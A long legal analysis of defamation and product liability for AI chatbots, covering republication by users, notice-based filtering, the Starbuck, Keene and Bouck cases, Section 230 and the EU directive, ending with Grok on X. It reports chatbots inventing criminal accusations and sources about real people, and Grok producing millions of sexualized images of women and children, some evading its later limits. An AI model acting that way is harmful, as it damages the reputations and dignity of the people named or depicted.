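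In *Curley v. Vick*, the California Court of Appeal thought there was "perhaps room for inference" that the building's owners could have foreseen some repetition. But the trial judge had found that the owners did not cause the posting, and because of that finding the court would not hold them liable for it.

Reyes would need to rely more on comment d, which concerns the habits of ordinary people. A fraud conviction is the kind of discreditable claim people repeat about their neighbours, and a homeowner choosing a builder has an obvious reason to discuss it with family or friends. It is less clear that the developer should have expected a public post.

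A speaker's knowledge of the recipient can matter a great deal. Chandler argued that Berlin should have expected a leak because his client, Robert Eringer, had published espionage books and a court had once described him as a freelance journalist. Pillard found that insufficient without evidence that Berlin had supplied the report for a news story. Chatbot developers often know less about their users than Berlin could have known about Eringer, but a prompt may reveal the user's plans. Someone who asks for a neighbourhood newsletter article about Reyes has told the chatbot that other people will read the answer, while the homeowner asked a question without indicating that anyone else would see the response.

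The usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes probably does not count as a sign that the information should not be repeated, because it only warns the reader to check the answer. A developer could mark answers about named people confidential, as Berlin marked his report, but the label would be a weak sign when the chatbot also offers a button for sharing the conversation.

### Does the user's decision break the chain?

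Even if the developer could foresee the post, it can argue that the homeowner's free choice was the real cause of the harm. An English court accepted a version of this argument in *Ward v Weeks* (1830), when it said that a man who repeated a slander had acted as a free agent outside the first speaker's control. Later courts disagreed about whether the case set a general rule.

In *Slipper v BBC*, decided in the early 1990s, a former detective complained that a BBC film had defamed him and that newspaper reviews had spread the damage. The BBC asked the English Court of Appeal to remove the reviews from his claim before trial, and the court refused. Lord Justice Bingham wrote that defamatory statements tend to "percolate through underground channels and contaminate hidden springs", but that courts usually have to ignore such effects because nobody can prove them. An online repost is easier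 to trace than gossip, so this obstacle is smaller for Reyes.

The court returned to the question in the case against Victoria Beckham. The owners of an autograph shop alleged that in March 2001 she had told three customers that the shop sold fakes, including a photograph supposedly signed by her husband, David Beckham. The *Daily Mirror* and other papers reported the incident, and the owners claimed that their turnover fell by £37,225 over the next four months. The trial judge removed the press coverage from the case, partly because the reporters had acted independently.

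The England and Wales Court of Appeal, in *McManus v Beckham* (2002), restored the press coverage to the claim. Lord Justice Laws thought that earlier judges had looked without success for an objective test of when a third party's act breaks the chain of causation. In his view, courts have to decide whether it is just to hold the first speaker responsible. On that approach, the homeowner's free choice is one consideration among several, alongside what the developer could have expected.

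American courts that follow section 576(c) reach a similar result by treating foreseeability as part of legal causation. *Curley* called it a "principal element" of proximate cause, the legal term for a cause close enough to the harm to justify liability. Under this approach, the homeowner's choice to post does not by itself free the developer from liability if the developer should have expected that choice.

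Reyes would still have to show that the harm came from the chatbot's claim and not from another source. In *Brown*, rumours about the bank had circulated before its president spoke to the newspaper, and the Iowa court thought that evidence of those rumours would tend to reduce the damages. If people in Reyes's town were already calling the builder a fraud, the developer could argue for lower damages on the same ground.

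Users may also change the wording when they repeat a chatbot's answer. Suppose the large account had shortened the answer to "convicted crook". Lord Justice Waller explained in the Beckham case that a claimant who sues over the original statement, and treats the repetition as part of the damage, does not need an exact repetition. It can be enough that others repeated part of the "sting", or defamatory meaning. A claimant who sues separately over the later publication faces a stricter comparison.

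### Starbuck v. Meta

*Starbuck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) began with a third party's screenshot of a chatbot's answer. According to the complaint, on 5 August 2024 an X account called WilkinsHarley.Com replied to the activist Robby Starbuck with answers from Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. The answers falsely placed him at the Capitol during the riot of 6 January 2021 and linked him to the QAnon conspiracy theory.

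Starbuck was then campaigning against diversity policies at Harley-Davidson. In a post quoted by Fortune, he said a dealership unhappy with him had published the screenshot as an attack.

Starbuck complained on X the same day, tagging Mark Zuckerberg and other Meta executives, and his lawyer wrote to the company's chief legal officer. On about 8 August another X user, with 731 followers, posted screenshots of similar answers. By the time Starbuck sued in April 2025, the first post had more than 600 views, and the second had 1,723 views and five reposts. His court complaint also describes false answers that Meta AI gave directly to other people, including the president of a Washington think tank.

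The foreseeability argument is stronger for the second post than the first. On 5 August Meta could have known in a general way that people share damaging claims about activists. Three days later it also had complaints about these particular claims, and its chatbot was still making them. Starbuck could have added that Meta offered the chatbot inside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, where sharing is routine. Both screenshots appeared on X, but under *Chandler* a speaker does not have to foresee the exact form of the repetition.

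Meta was at first inconsistent about whose statements these were. Its outside lawyer said the company was investigating. But an email from a Facebook support address told Starbuck's lawyer Meta did not see how it could be responsible, and suggested contacting "the party responsible for posting the content". Starbuck's letter was about what Meta's own chatbot had said, while that advice would make sense for a complaint about another user's post.

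The case settled in August 2025 without a ruling on any of these questions, so it is unknown whether Meta would have had to pay for the screenshots. As Duffy reports in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor*, Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias and false answers. He had asked for $5 million, and Meta would not comment on any financial terms. At trial, Starbuck would probably also have had to prove actual malice, because he was a well-known activist.

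### Does the rule have a limit?

Critics of this view worry that a developer could owe damages for anything that strangers do with its output. Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on Massachusetts's highest court, made a strong version of this objection in a newspaper libel case. He wrote that a first speaker is "not bound to anticipate the general probability" of other people's wrongful repetition. The Wisconsin Supreme Court quoted him with approval in *Lehner v. Kelley* (1934) and said that most authority supported his position. If Volokh is right about the majority view today, many states have since moved away from that position.

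Holmes's objection is especially strong for AI because developers serve so many people. Suppose a model gives a million false answers about named people and users post one in every 10,000. The developer can be almost certain that about 100 will appear online, but any particular answer will probably stay private. Holmes would not have held the developer liable based on that general probability. Comment d supports the opposite conclusion, because a "known tendency of human beings" is itself a general probability.

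The English judges in the Beckham case sought a middle position. Waller worried that if foreseeability were the only test, damages for repetition would follow almost automatically. He discussed a case in which a ball hit out of a cricket ground had injured a woman on the road. Players had hit balls onto the road about six times in 28 years, so the accident was foreseeable, but the House of Lords held that a reasonable person could disregard such a small risk. Waller proposed asking whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have seen a "significant risk" that the press would repeat the claim and increase the damage.

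Laws said he agreed with Waller, but described the test as whether the defendant foresaw, or should have foreseen, that further publication would "probably" happen. The two versions could produce different results, because a one-in-five chance that a user will post an answer might well be a significant risk without making repetition probable. If the chance were one in 10,000, Reyes would have trouble under either version.

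A small risk may still count when it is easy to prevent. Waller quoted Lord Reid's view that a reasonable person ignores a real risk only for a good reason, such as the considerable cost of removing it. If a developer could easily stop its chatbot from reporting criminal convictions it has not found in any source, the fact that reposts are rare would be a weaker excuse. But this argument is close to a claim that the developer was careless, which Reyes has to prove anyway.

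*Chandler* sets another limit by requiring that roughly similar repetition was foreseeable. In Reyes's case, a court could reasonably find that the developer should have expected the homeowner to tell neighbours or post in a local group. It might hesitate to find the same about repetition by an account with a huge following that drew 300,000 views.

The worry about unlimited liability therefore seems overstated, but so does the claim that existing cases already make developers liable for every viral screenshot. The successful claims mostly involve someone who spoke to a newspaper or another organisation that distributes information. Comment d plausibly allows a court to extend them to output given to an ordinary chatbot user, but the court would have to choose to do so.

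In England, repetition may also determine whether Reyes has a viable claim. The Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation, and Tedone, writing for Inforrm, expects claimants to struggle when the only person who saw the statement did not believe it. She sees wider republication of AI falsehoods as one of the questions English courts have yet to face.

### Dividing Reyes's damages

Suppose Reyes proves $100,000 in lost work. The homeowner hired another builder, which cost Reyes $5,000. Reyes lost another $15,000 in business from people who saw the homeowner's post and $80,000 from people who saw the large account's repost. Assume that the developer and both posters were at fault and that Section 230 protects none of them.

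| Source of the loss | Amount | Liable under section 576(c) | Liable under New York's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's answer to the homeowner | $5,000 | Developer | Developer |
| The homeowner's post | $15,000 | Homeowner, and the developer if it had reason to expect the post | Homeowner |
| The large account's repost | $80,000 | Account owner, and the homeowner and developer if each had reason to expect the repost | Account owner |

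The developer would owe $5,000 under New York's rule. Under section 576(c) it could owe $20,000 if it had reason to expect only the homeowner's post, or the full $100,000 if it also had reason to expect the large repost. Most of the money in dispute therefore depends on how precisely a court requires the developer to have foreseen the spread.

Reyes cannot collect twice for the same loss. In *Lehner*, for example, a Wisconsin weekly with a circulation of about 700 copied a false story about a lawyer from a larger newspaper. The lawyer settled with the larger paper and then sued the weekly, which argued that the settlement already covered the harm the weekly's copy had caused.

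The court agreed with the weekly that if the first publisher were liable for the copying, a complete settlement with that publisher would end the claim against the copier. But Wisconsin did not then hold first publishers liable for unauthorised repetition, so the lawyer's claim could continue. In a state that follows section 576(c), the same reasoning could hurt Reyes, because a full settlement with the developer might end the claims against both posters. Reyes's lawyer would therefore want the agreement to specify which losses it covered.

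If the owner of the large account paid the $80,000 first, Reyes could still seek the remaining $20,000 from the developer. The court would need separate findings about each publication. In *Curley*, the trial judge entered one judgment against the building's owners and the airline for both the letter and its posting. The appeal court could not separate the two, so it ordered a new trial for all of them.

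A developer that paid Reyes the whole $100,000 might try to recover part of it from the posters, who may have made a damaging accusation without checking it. But if Section 230 protected both posters, Reyes could seek the $95,000 in losses from their posts only from the developer. That claim would be available only in a state that follows section 576(c), and only if Section 230 did not also protect the developer.

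## The view that responsibility begins with notice or careless design

The $100,000 example assumed that the developer was at fault for the false answer, but Reyes would have to prove that. Two intermediate positions address when a developer is at fault. Under the first, a developer becomes responsible when someone tells it about a specific falsehood and it lets the model keep producing it. Under the second, a developer is responsible if it built the model without the precautions that careful developers take.

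In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) would hold a model's creator liable if a defective design led to a false statement, or if the creator learned of the statement and kept publishing it despite an opportunity to correct it. He thinks courts can reach both results without new legislation, because defamation law has never required a human author. A Georgia court once allowed libel liability against a telephone company whose directory printed a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear".

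### Notice and blocking

Volokh set out the best-known version of the notice rule in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy. In his example, a chatbot invented a federal prosecution of a man he calls R.R. and made up quotations about it that it attributed to real publications. When the company designed its model, it almost certainly did not know that the model would accuse R.R. of anything. But if R.R. writes to say that the quotations don't exist and that no court has a record of the case, an employee can check both points with a few searches, and the company then knows that the claim is probably false.

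Volokh would have the company add the claim to a list. Software would check each answer against the list and delete any match before the user saw it, so the company wouldn't need to alter the model. Volokh argues that a company that failed to do this fairly promptly would be acting with actual malice, like the newspaper in a 1989 Supreme Court case whose staff never listened to tapes that might have cleared the man they were writing about.

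The company would only have to take reasonable steps to meet this duty, and Volokh expects any filter to miss some versions of the claim and block some innocent sentences. The company would not have to investigate a real dispute, as when a chatbot accurately reports a credible newspaper's allegation and the subject denies it. But if a company argued that filtering was impractical, Volokh would make it prove this. He finds it hard to believe that a firm whose model can pass the bar exam cannot check whether an answer links a given name to an embezzlement conviction.

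Notice is most important for public figures, because private people like Reyes can rely on negligence. Volokh compares negligence claims against AI companies to lawsuits over badly designed products in *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. Such a claim could succeed even if nobody had complained before the harmful answer.

People can also send false notices. A builder who really had defrauded customers could send the same letter as Reyes. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, point out that people have abused copyright takedown rules, and that some have made up lawsuits and court judgments to get truthful material about themselves removed. The developer therefore has to check complaints as well as answers. Checking a supposed conviction can be as hard for the developer as it was for the homeowner.

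### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, whose lawsuit against Meta settled in 2025, sued Google in Delaware that October. On 24 July 2026, in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the claim. At that stage a judge assumes the complaint's factual allegations are true, so the opinion doesn't establish what Google's systems produced.

According to the complaint, Starbuck first told Google in December 2023 that its chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google merged Bard into its newer system, Gemini, that month. Starbuck sent further notices on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and both reached Google's legal department.

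He is suing over 22 outputs dated from 14 August to 17 October 2025, all after both notices. Nine accuse him of sexual misconduct and four place him at the Capitol riot. The last one claims that he shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment.

Google argued that Starbuck had not shown publication, because he had not identified who received the outputs. Starbuck alleged that his children and colleagues had received them, and that two unnamed people had approached him about statements they had received from Google's AI. He also alleged that, according to the AI's own output, 2,843,917 users had received false statements about him. Google objected that he was relying on a system he accused of constant fabrication. Judge Adams replied that it was at least possible that the system tracked its users and had counted them correctly, which is enough at this stage under Delaware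 law. Adams inferred from the count that at least some people other than Starbuck had seen the 22 outputs.

The figure is very weak evidence because a chatbot that can invent a criminal record can also invent a user count, and the opinion does not mention any log or other record that supports the number. The judge warned that Starbuck may find it hard to prove who received the outputs, and Starbuck's own lawyer acknowledged that identifying the two unnamed people could be a problem. If the case continues, Google's records could replace the chatbot's figure.

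To establish actual malice, Starbuck must eventually prove what particular people at Google knew. One way, the judge said, would be to show that the notices identified the same 22 statements and reached the employees responsible for policing the AI's output, and that those employees could have acted but did nothing. Google objected that Starbuck had not attached the notices to his complaint. The judge replied that Google had not produced them either, and declined to assume that its legal department had no responsibility for the outputs. Starbuck also alleged that the AI had invented its sources and had admitted to a "deliberate, engineered" bias against people like him, but the supposed admission has the same weakness as the user count.

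The notice theory is difficult to apply because the outputs vary. A letter sent on 12 August could not have warned Google about the shooting unless the system had already invented it. If the letters mentioned the Capitol riot, the four later outputs about it would be strong evidence of recklessness, and Volokh's list might have stopped them, but it would not have stopped a new accusation. Henderson and colleagues think that a company may be liable if it knows its software regularly produces a particular falsehood, but that knowing about falsehoods in general may not be enough. Starbuck's case falls between the two, since he alleges that Google knew its AI kept inventing misconduct by him. After several such warnings, a company could reasonably stop its chatbot from attributing crimes to him without a source it has checked.

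Adams left most of the larger questions open. Google had assumed, for this motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory, so the judge took no position on that. The judge declined to consider Google's disclaimers because there was no evidence of which users had seen them, and distinguished *Walters* because that ruling came after the parties had gathered evidence. The judge also did not need to choose between Delaware and Tennessee law, since Starbuck's alleged emotional distress was enough under either. Google's three grounds for dismissal did not include Section 230, and the judge did not discuss liability for users' reposts.

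### Keene v. Google

James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google in federal court in Illinois over its AI Overviews. Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of the case to continue in September 2026, and Keene filed a new complaint on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). Durkin treated Keene as a limited public figure, someone who is a public figure only on certain subjects, so Keene must prove actual malice.

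Keene alleges that in late May 2025 Google's overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence, at one point for murdering three women. One cited a Wikipedia article that, according to the complaint, did not contain this claim. He complained on 27 and 31 May and again after 27 June. He says Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI. Yet on 15 June 2026, according to the complaint, an overview again stated that he was serving a life sentence without parole.

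If Keene proves these facts, his case will test Volokh's theory more clearly than Starbuck's case. The 2026 statement repeated the substance of the one he had complained about, and the apology suggests that someone at Google had accepted that the earlier statement was wrong. Federal courts also require a claim to be plausible, a stricter test than Delaware's. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* advises companies to set up a process for correcting errors quickly, because courts will probably treat inaction after notice as evidence of reckless disregard.

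Some of Keene's newer allegations would be harder to put on a list. He objects to overviews from July and September 2026 that called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He says he never sold guns and was never a kingpin. A filter would have to distinguish those descriptions from accurate accounts of his past, and people may disagree about what makes someone a kingpin.

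Google also argued in January 2026 that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of their disclaimers, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). Durkin found that whether Keene's overviews carried a disclaimer was a disputed fact, so he could not dismiss the case on that ground.

### How a developer can act on a notice

A developer that accepts Reyes's complaint can change the model, the sources it consults, or what happens to an answer after the model writes it.

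The quickest step is to block the name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error message when it was about to write certain names. These included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom it had falsely described as guilty in a bribery case, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom it had falsely accused of sexual harassment. Such a block stops a falsehood in almost any wording, but it also prevents ChatGPT from mentioning anyone else called Brian Hood. It could also hurt Reyes, because a customer who asked for a list of local builders would not see Reyes's name, and one who asked about Reyes directly might find the error message suspicious.

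Volokh's filter is narrower because it would block only the combination of Reyes and a fraud conviction. A simple word search would miss "Reyes went to prison for cheating clients" and might delete "Reyes has never had a fraud conviction". A second AI model that compares meanings would catch more rewordings, but it would add cost and make its own mistakes.

Such filters have more trouble with people who share a name. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) mentions the case of Jeffrey Battle, a technology expert. An AI system attributed to him the acts of a convicted terrorist with the same name. A filter that blocked every statement linking Battle to terrorism would protect the expert but also block true statements about the terrorist. To avoid this, the filter would have to tell the two men apart, which the AI system had failed to do.

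If the chatbot searches the web before it answers, the developer can exclude an unreliable page or direct the model to a better one. This works when the error came from the page, but it would not have helped the Munich publishers or, by his account, Keene, because the sources Google cited did not contain the false claims. A stricter design would let the chatbot mention a criminal conviction only by quoting a source word for word. That would stop it from inventing convictions, though it would still repeat a newspaper's mistakes.

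The developer can also retrain the model on examples of the right answer, or use "unlearning", a group of methods that make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. Unlearning is a poor fit for an invented claim, because the claim may not appear in the training data. Henderson and colleagues report that an older version of ChatGPT generated a false claim that a court had found their co-author Mark Lemley, a law professor, liable for misappropriating trade secrets. They suspect that the model associated Lemley with the subject because he writes about it. A developer would have to weaken that partly true association to remove the false claim.

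Retraining can also correct the model's answer to the question the developer tests but not to other wordings of it, and the error may return in the next version. A developer that has released a model for anyone to download cannot correct the copies other people run. In 2024, Binns and Edwards wrote that researchers were still studying whether it is technically feasible to erase or correct personal data in these models.

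English judges faced a similar problem with search engines. In 2009 Mr Justice Eady held that Google was not the publisher of automatically generated extracts in its search results, even after a complaint, partly because it could block particular web addresses but could not ensure that the words never appeared again. In a later case about Google's blogging service, the Court of Appeal held that a company could become a publisher after notice, even if its service was automated. Binns and Edwards consider the 2009 ruling a questionable precedent for search engines, and even more so for chatbots. Since perfect correction is difficult, it seems sensible to require only reasonable steps, as Volokh does, rather than excuse companies entirely.

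### The screenshot that a correction cannot reach

Suppose the developer reads Reyes's letter within an hour of receiving it on day two and installs a filter that works perfectly. Nobody else receives the false answer from the chatbot, but the large account still reposts the homeowner's screenshot on day three.

Under a pure notice rule, the developer would owe Reyes none of the $100,000, because it had no notice when it produced the answer and it acted properly afterwards. Even if it had ignored the letter, it would be liable only for later answers, and all of Reyes's losses come from the first one. Reyes learned of the problem only because the homeowner posted the screenshot. If customers had read the answer and hired someone else, Reyes would have had no reason to complain until it was too late, and might never have found out.

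The rule works much better for Keene. When a system gives the same false answer to new people for a year, most of the harm comes after the first complaint, so a quick correction would prevent most of it. A notice rule therefore protects someone more when the harm comes from repeated answers than when it comes from one answer that people copy.

Binns and Edwards describe a low-quality website that published a quotation Reuben Binns had never given, which they assume a language model had made up. A successful claim against the website would not prevent a chatbot from producing the quotation again, so a person misquoted in this way has to deal with the model and the copies separately.

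The developer does control one kind of copy, because some chatbots let users share a conversation through a link to a page on the developer's own site. If the homeowner had posted such a link, the developer could have removed the page on day two, though people who had already taken screenshots would still have them. Henderson and colleagues think a takedown rule makes sense for material that stays on a site, but that it fits ordinary chatbot answers poorly because the system writes a new one each time.

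The law could also require the developer to warn the homeowner. American product liability law has a model in its rules on warnings after a sale. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, whether a seller must give one depends on whether it knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify the people who need the warning, whether they are likely to be unaware of the risk and able to act on the warning, and whether the risk is great enough to justify the burden of giving it.

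Reyes has a fairly good case on those factors. The letter told the developer about the claim, the homeowner probably has an account, and a short message could explain that the answer was wrong and that the developer has found no record of a conviction. If the message arrived on day two, the homeowner might delete the post before the large account saw it. By day four, deletion would remove only the original, though the homeowner could still ask the other account to delete its copy. A homeowner who received the warning and left the post up would also find it harder to claim that they honestly believed the accusation.

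A duty to warn other recipients would require the developer to search private conversations for them, and it might not have those conversations if a deployer ran the service. The warning would also remind some recipients of an accusation they had forgotten or never believed. Nor could the developer publish one correction for roughly the same audience that saw the mistake, as a newspaper can, because a chatbot's users did not all receive the same answer. Limiting the duty to serious claims and to recipients whom the developer can readily identify would avoid many of these problems. It would help Reyes only if the developer acted within about a day.

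### Standard precautions and a safe harbour

In a case like Reyes's, the developer's conduct before the chatbot answers matters more than notice, which comes too late for a falsehood that spreads at once. Henderson and colleagues worry that nobody may be liable under present law, because the developer did not know about the particular falsehood and a user who trusted the chatbot may not have been at fault for repeating it. They propose that courts stop considering state of mind when an AI system produces a defamatory statement. The developer would be liable only if it had not designed the system using standard practices for reducing the risk of false speech.

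Under this proposal, a developer that followed recognised best practices would have a "safe harbour" from liability, even if its model still produced a falsehood. The suggested practices include not using a purely generative model for a tool that claims to find things on the internet, having people correct the model during training, and limiting what it says on especially sensitive subjects. Developers might also have to respond to notices about persistent errors, and could lose the safe harbour if they ignored them, so the proposal can include much of Volokh's.

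They don't want the rule to be too strict either. If developers had to pay for every falsehood, they might build models that make only positive statements about people, or none at all. Such a model could not teach students about the crimes of historical figures or tell someone about a sexual predator's real convictions. They also worry that liability based on knowledge gives developers a reason not to find out what their models produce.

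A court would apply their test to Reyes's case by comparing the chatbot with a safer design available at the time. Reyes's lawyer might propose one that mentions a conviction only after finding a court record or a news report. An expert could testify about whether other developers used it, how many false accusations it would have prevented and how many true answers it would have blocked. A published list of best practices would help supply the evidence of reasonable care that was missing in *Walters*.

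The same list could also prevent Reyes from recovering anything. In an ordinary negligence case, following industry custom is evidence of care but does not prove it. Dickinson traces this rule in early lawsuits over passenger lifts and quotes Judge Learned Hand's 1932 remark that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new safety devices. Under a safe harbour, if every large developer let its chatbot report convictions without checking a source, and the official list allowed this, Reyes could not argue that they were all careless.

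Much would therefore depend on who wrote the list and how often they revised it. Dickinson is generally sceptical of special rules for new technologies, because large companies tend to influence them and the rules go out of date. AI products have changed quickly since Henderson and colleagues wrote in 2023, which supports the concern about outdated rules. But case-by-case litigation leaves developers unsure what the law requires until someone has been harmed, and it depends on victims who can afford experts. A safe harbour that expired after a year or two unless regulators renewed it would meet part of Dickinson's objection.

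The proposal also has a constitutional problem, because actual malice is a First Amendment rule that legislatures cannot abolish for public figures who sue AI companies. Henderson and colleagues argue that the rule makes less sense for a system with no state of mind. Volokh thinks AI output deserves as much First Amendment protection as a newspaper, because it reflects the company's effort to give reliable answers and because readers benefit from it. Unless courts create an exception, the careless-design test will be available mainly to private people like Reyes, and public figures like Starbuck will still depend on notice or other evidence of recklessness.

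Even after a finding of careless design, liability for the screenshot would depend on whether the state followed New York's rule or section 576(c).

### Wrong doses and the EU's new product rules

For harms other than defamation, a claimant may first have to show that the developer owed a duty of care. The law professor Jane Bambauer thinks this will depend on how courts see the relationship between a chatbot and its user (University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, *Negligent AI Speech*, 2023). If a chatbot says a poisonous mushroom is safe, a court might treat the answer like a passage in a book, and readers who follow bad advice in books usually cannot sue for negligence. A court might instead hold a specialised medical or financial system to the duties of a doctor or adviser. Bambauer would start by presuming that AI output is like search results or mass media.

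That presumption would protect developers against many claims over wrong doses and make it difficult to sue over the invented report of a collapsed bridge. It would do little for them in Reyes's case, since newspapers and broadcasters have always been liable for defamation.

For some physical harms, the European Union does not require an injured person to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Under its new Product Liability Directive, which expressly includes software and AI systems, the person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

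The directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the loss or corruption of data that the claimant did not use professionally, and damage to property other than the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes. It does not cover damage to reputation or pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not result from an injury or damaged property. Reyes could not use the directive to recover the $100,000 in lost work, and would have to rely on national defamation law. The directive might cover a diagnosed depressive illness caused by the accusation, or one caused by a fake sexual image.

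It is uncertain whether the directive applies even to a patient who took the wrong dose. Its preamble excludes information as such, including the content of media files and e-books. Under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 against a woman who had followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours, when the columnist had meant minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is also just information. The patient could reply that the software is the product, and that part of its function is to produce safe answers.

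If courts accept the patient's argument, the directive will also affect cases where users pass harmful output to others. It does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to a victim when another person's act contributed to the damage. Suppose the patient posted the dose online and a stranger took it. The stranger would still have to prove that the defect caused the injury, but the developer could not reduce what it owed by pointing to the patient's decision to post.

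## The platform's share, and the case of Grok on X

By day seven, the accusation against Dana Reyes has 300,000 views. Only the two posters and the social network can take it down, and the network's recommendations have probably helped it spread. But the network owes Reyes almost nothing under American law. Section 230 would let it leave both posts up even if Reyes sent it proof that no court had a record of the conviction.

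### Hosting a post and writing an answer

Section 230's immunity covers recommending posts as well as storing them. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described a site's features for connecting users as "content-neutral tools" and held that the immunity covered them. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, concludes that a platform has its strongest defence when a user makes an image with an outside AI tool and posts it.

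Section 230 can protect a company for one part of its site and not for another. The housing site Roommates.com required users to answer allegedly discriminatory questions, and the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not cover the resulting profiles. It did cover what users wrote in an open "Additional Comments" box, where the site gave no instructions about what to write. Since that case, courts have usually asked whether the company "materially contributed" to what made the content unlawful.

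Volokh applies this test to chatbots in *Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, on The Volokh Conspiracy. If a company's program writes an accusation that appears in none of its sources, he thinks the company has clearly contributed to the falsehood. He rejects the objection that a language model learned all its words from other people's writing, because human writers did too. Someone who reposts a libellous article is immune, but someone who builds a new libel from single words on many web pages is its author.

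Volokh also points out that when a website is immune, the victim can at least in theory sue whoever wrote the post. But only the chatbot's developer could count as the author of the sentence about Reyes. The Munich court had a similar worry about the publishers in its case.

Volokh accepts the law professor Derek Bambauer's point that a chatbot may still be immune when it accurately summarises existing material. Jess Miers, whom Volokh cites, went further in 2023, arguing that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT and similar tools.

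In two rulings on 24 March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court for northern California distinguished between writing content and recommending it. Both cases concerned scam advertisements on Facebook that promoted Chinese penny stocks. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative AI tool had written some of the false text and made some of the images. Seeborg refused to apply Section 230 at that stage. He wrote that although the scammers had supplied the idea, "that language is still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. Seeborg dismissed that case because the scammers alone had chosen the content.

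If other courts followed both rulings, Reyes could sue the developer over the chatbot's answer but could not sue the network for recommending the screenshot. *Bouck* is a fragile precedent, though, because Seeborg assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and in June he dismissed their case for another reason, as Goldman reports in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). Once the plaintiffs argued that Meta itself made the false statements, their case became the kind of securities claim that federal law bars people from bringing under state law.

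The two roles are harder to separate when a platform has its own chatbot. On X, people often reply to a doubtful post by asking "@Grok is this true?" Suppose someone asked this under the Reyes screenshot and Grok answered that the conviction was real. X would only be hosting the screenshot, but the false confirmation would come from the company's own product. Villanueva compares this to a case where another federal appeals court allowed claims against a company whose own processing of public records had allegedly introduced errors. No court has yet set a clear rule for a chatbot that checks posts on its owner's platform.

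### Removal within 48 hours

Congress requires platforms to act on reports of one kind of content. Under the Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, platforms that host users' material must give people a way to report intimate images shared without consent, including deepfakes. Platforms must remove a reported image and copies of it within 48 hours, according to advice from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, which the Hays Post reprinted in *FTC* (2026).

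The removal rules are now in force. Newsroom America reported that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites by 20 May 2026. In *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), published in September, the agency asked victims to report any platform that missed the deadline.

The Act would not help Reyes, because a false claim about a fraud conviction is not an intimate image. Even when the Act does apply, a post can spread widely in 48 hours, and the victim has to find it before reporting it. The Act's definition also depends on nudity or explicit sexual content, so it may not cover a fake picture of someone in a bikini.

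Other countries have been moving in the same direction. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) catalogued 409 laws and policies on harmful online information and found that governments increasingly place duties on platforms as well as on the people who create and share it. It also found that newer measures more often target specific harms such as deepfakes and intimate images.

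### Grok on X, December 2025 and January 2026

xAI put Grok into X in December 2024. Paying users could tag the chatbot's account under a photograph and ask it to edit the picture, and the account would post the result publicly as a reply. A year later the company opened image generation to everyone on X, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026).

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in ordinary photographs, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses. Many of the people were women, and some were children. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post. In the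 next nine days it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many.

By 3 January, Grok's account had posted about "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. A chatbot's apology is weak evidence of what its owner knew, but news organisations were covering the problem by then. X said publicly that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to TechSpot (2026). On 6 January, X's head of product announced record engagement without mentioning the images.

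On 8 January X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later X announced that nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits also did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

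### How many images

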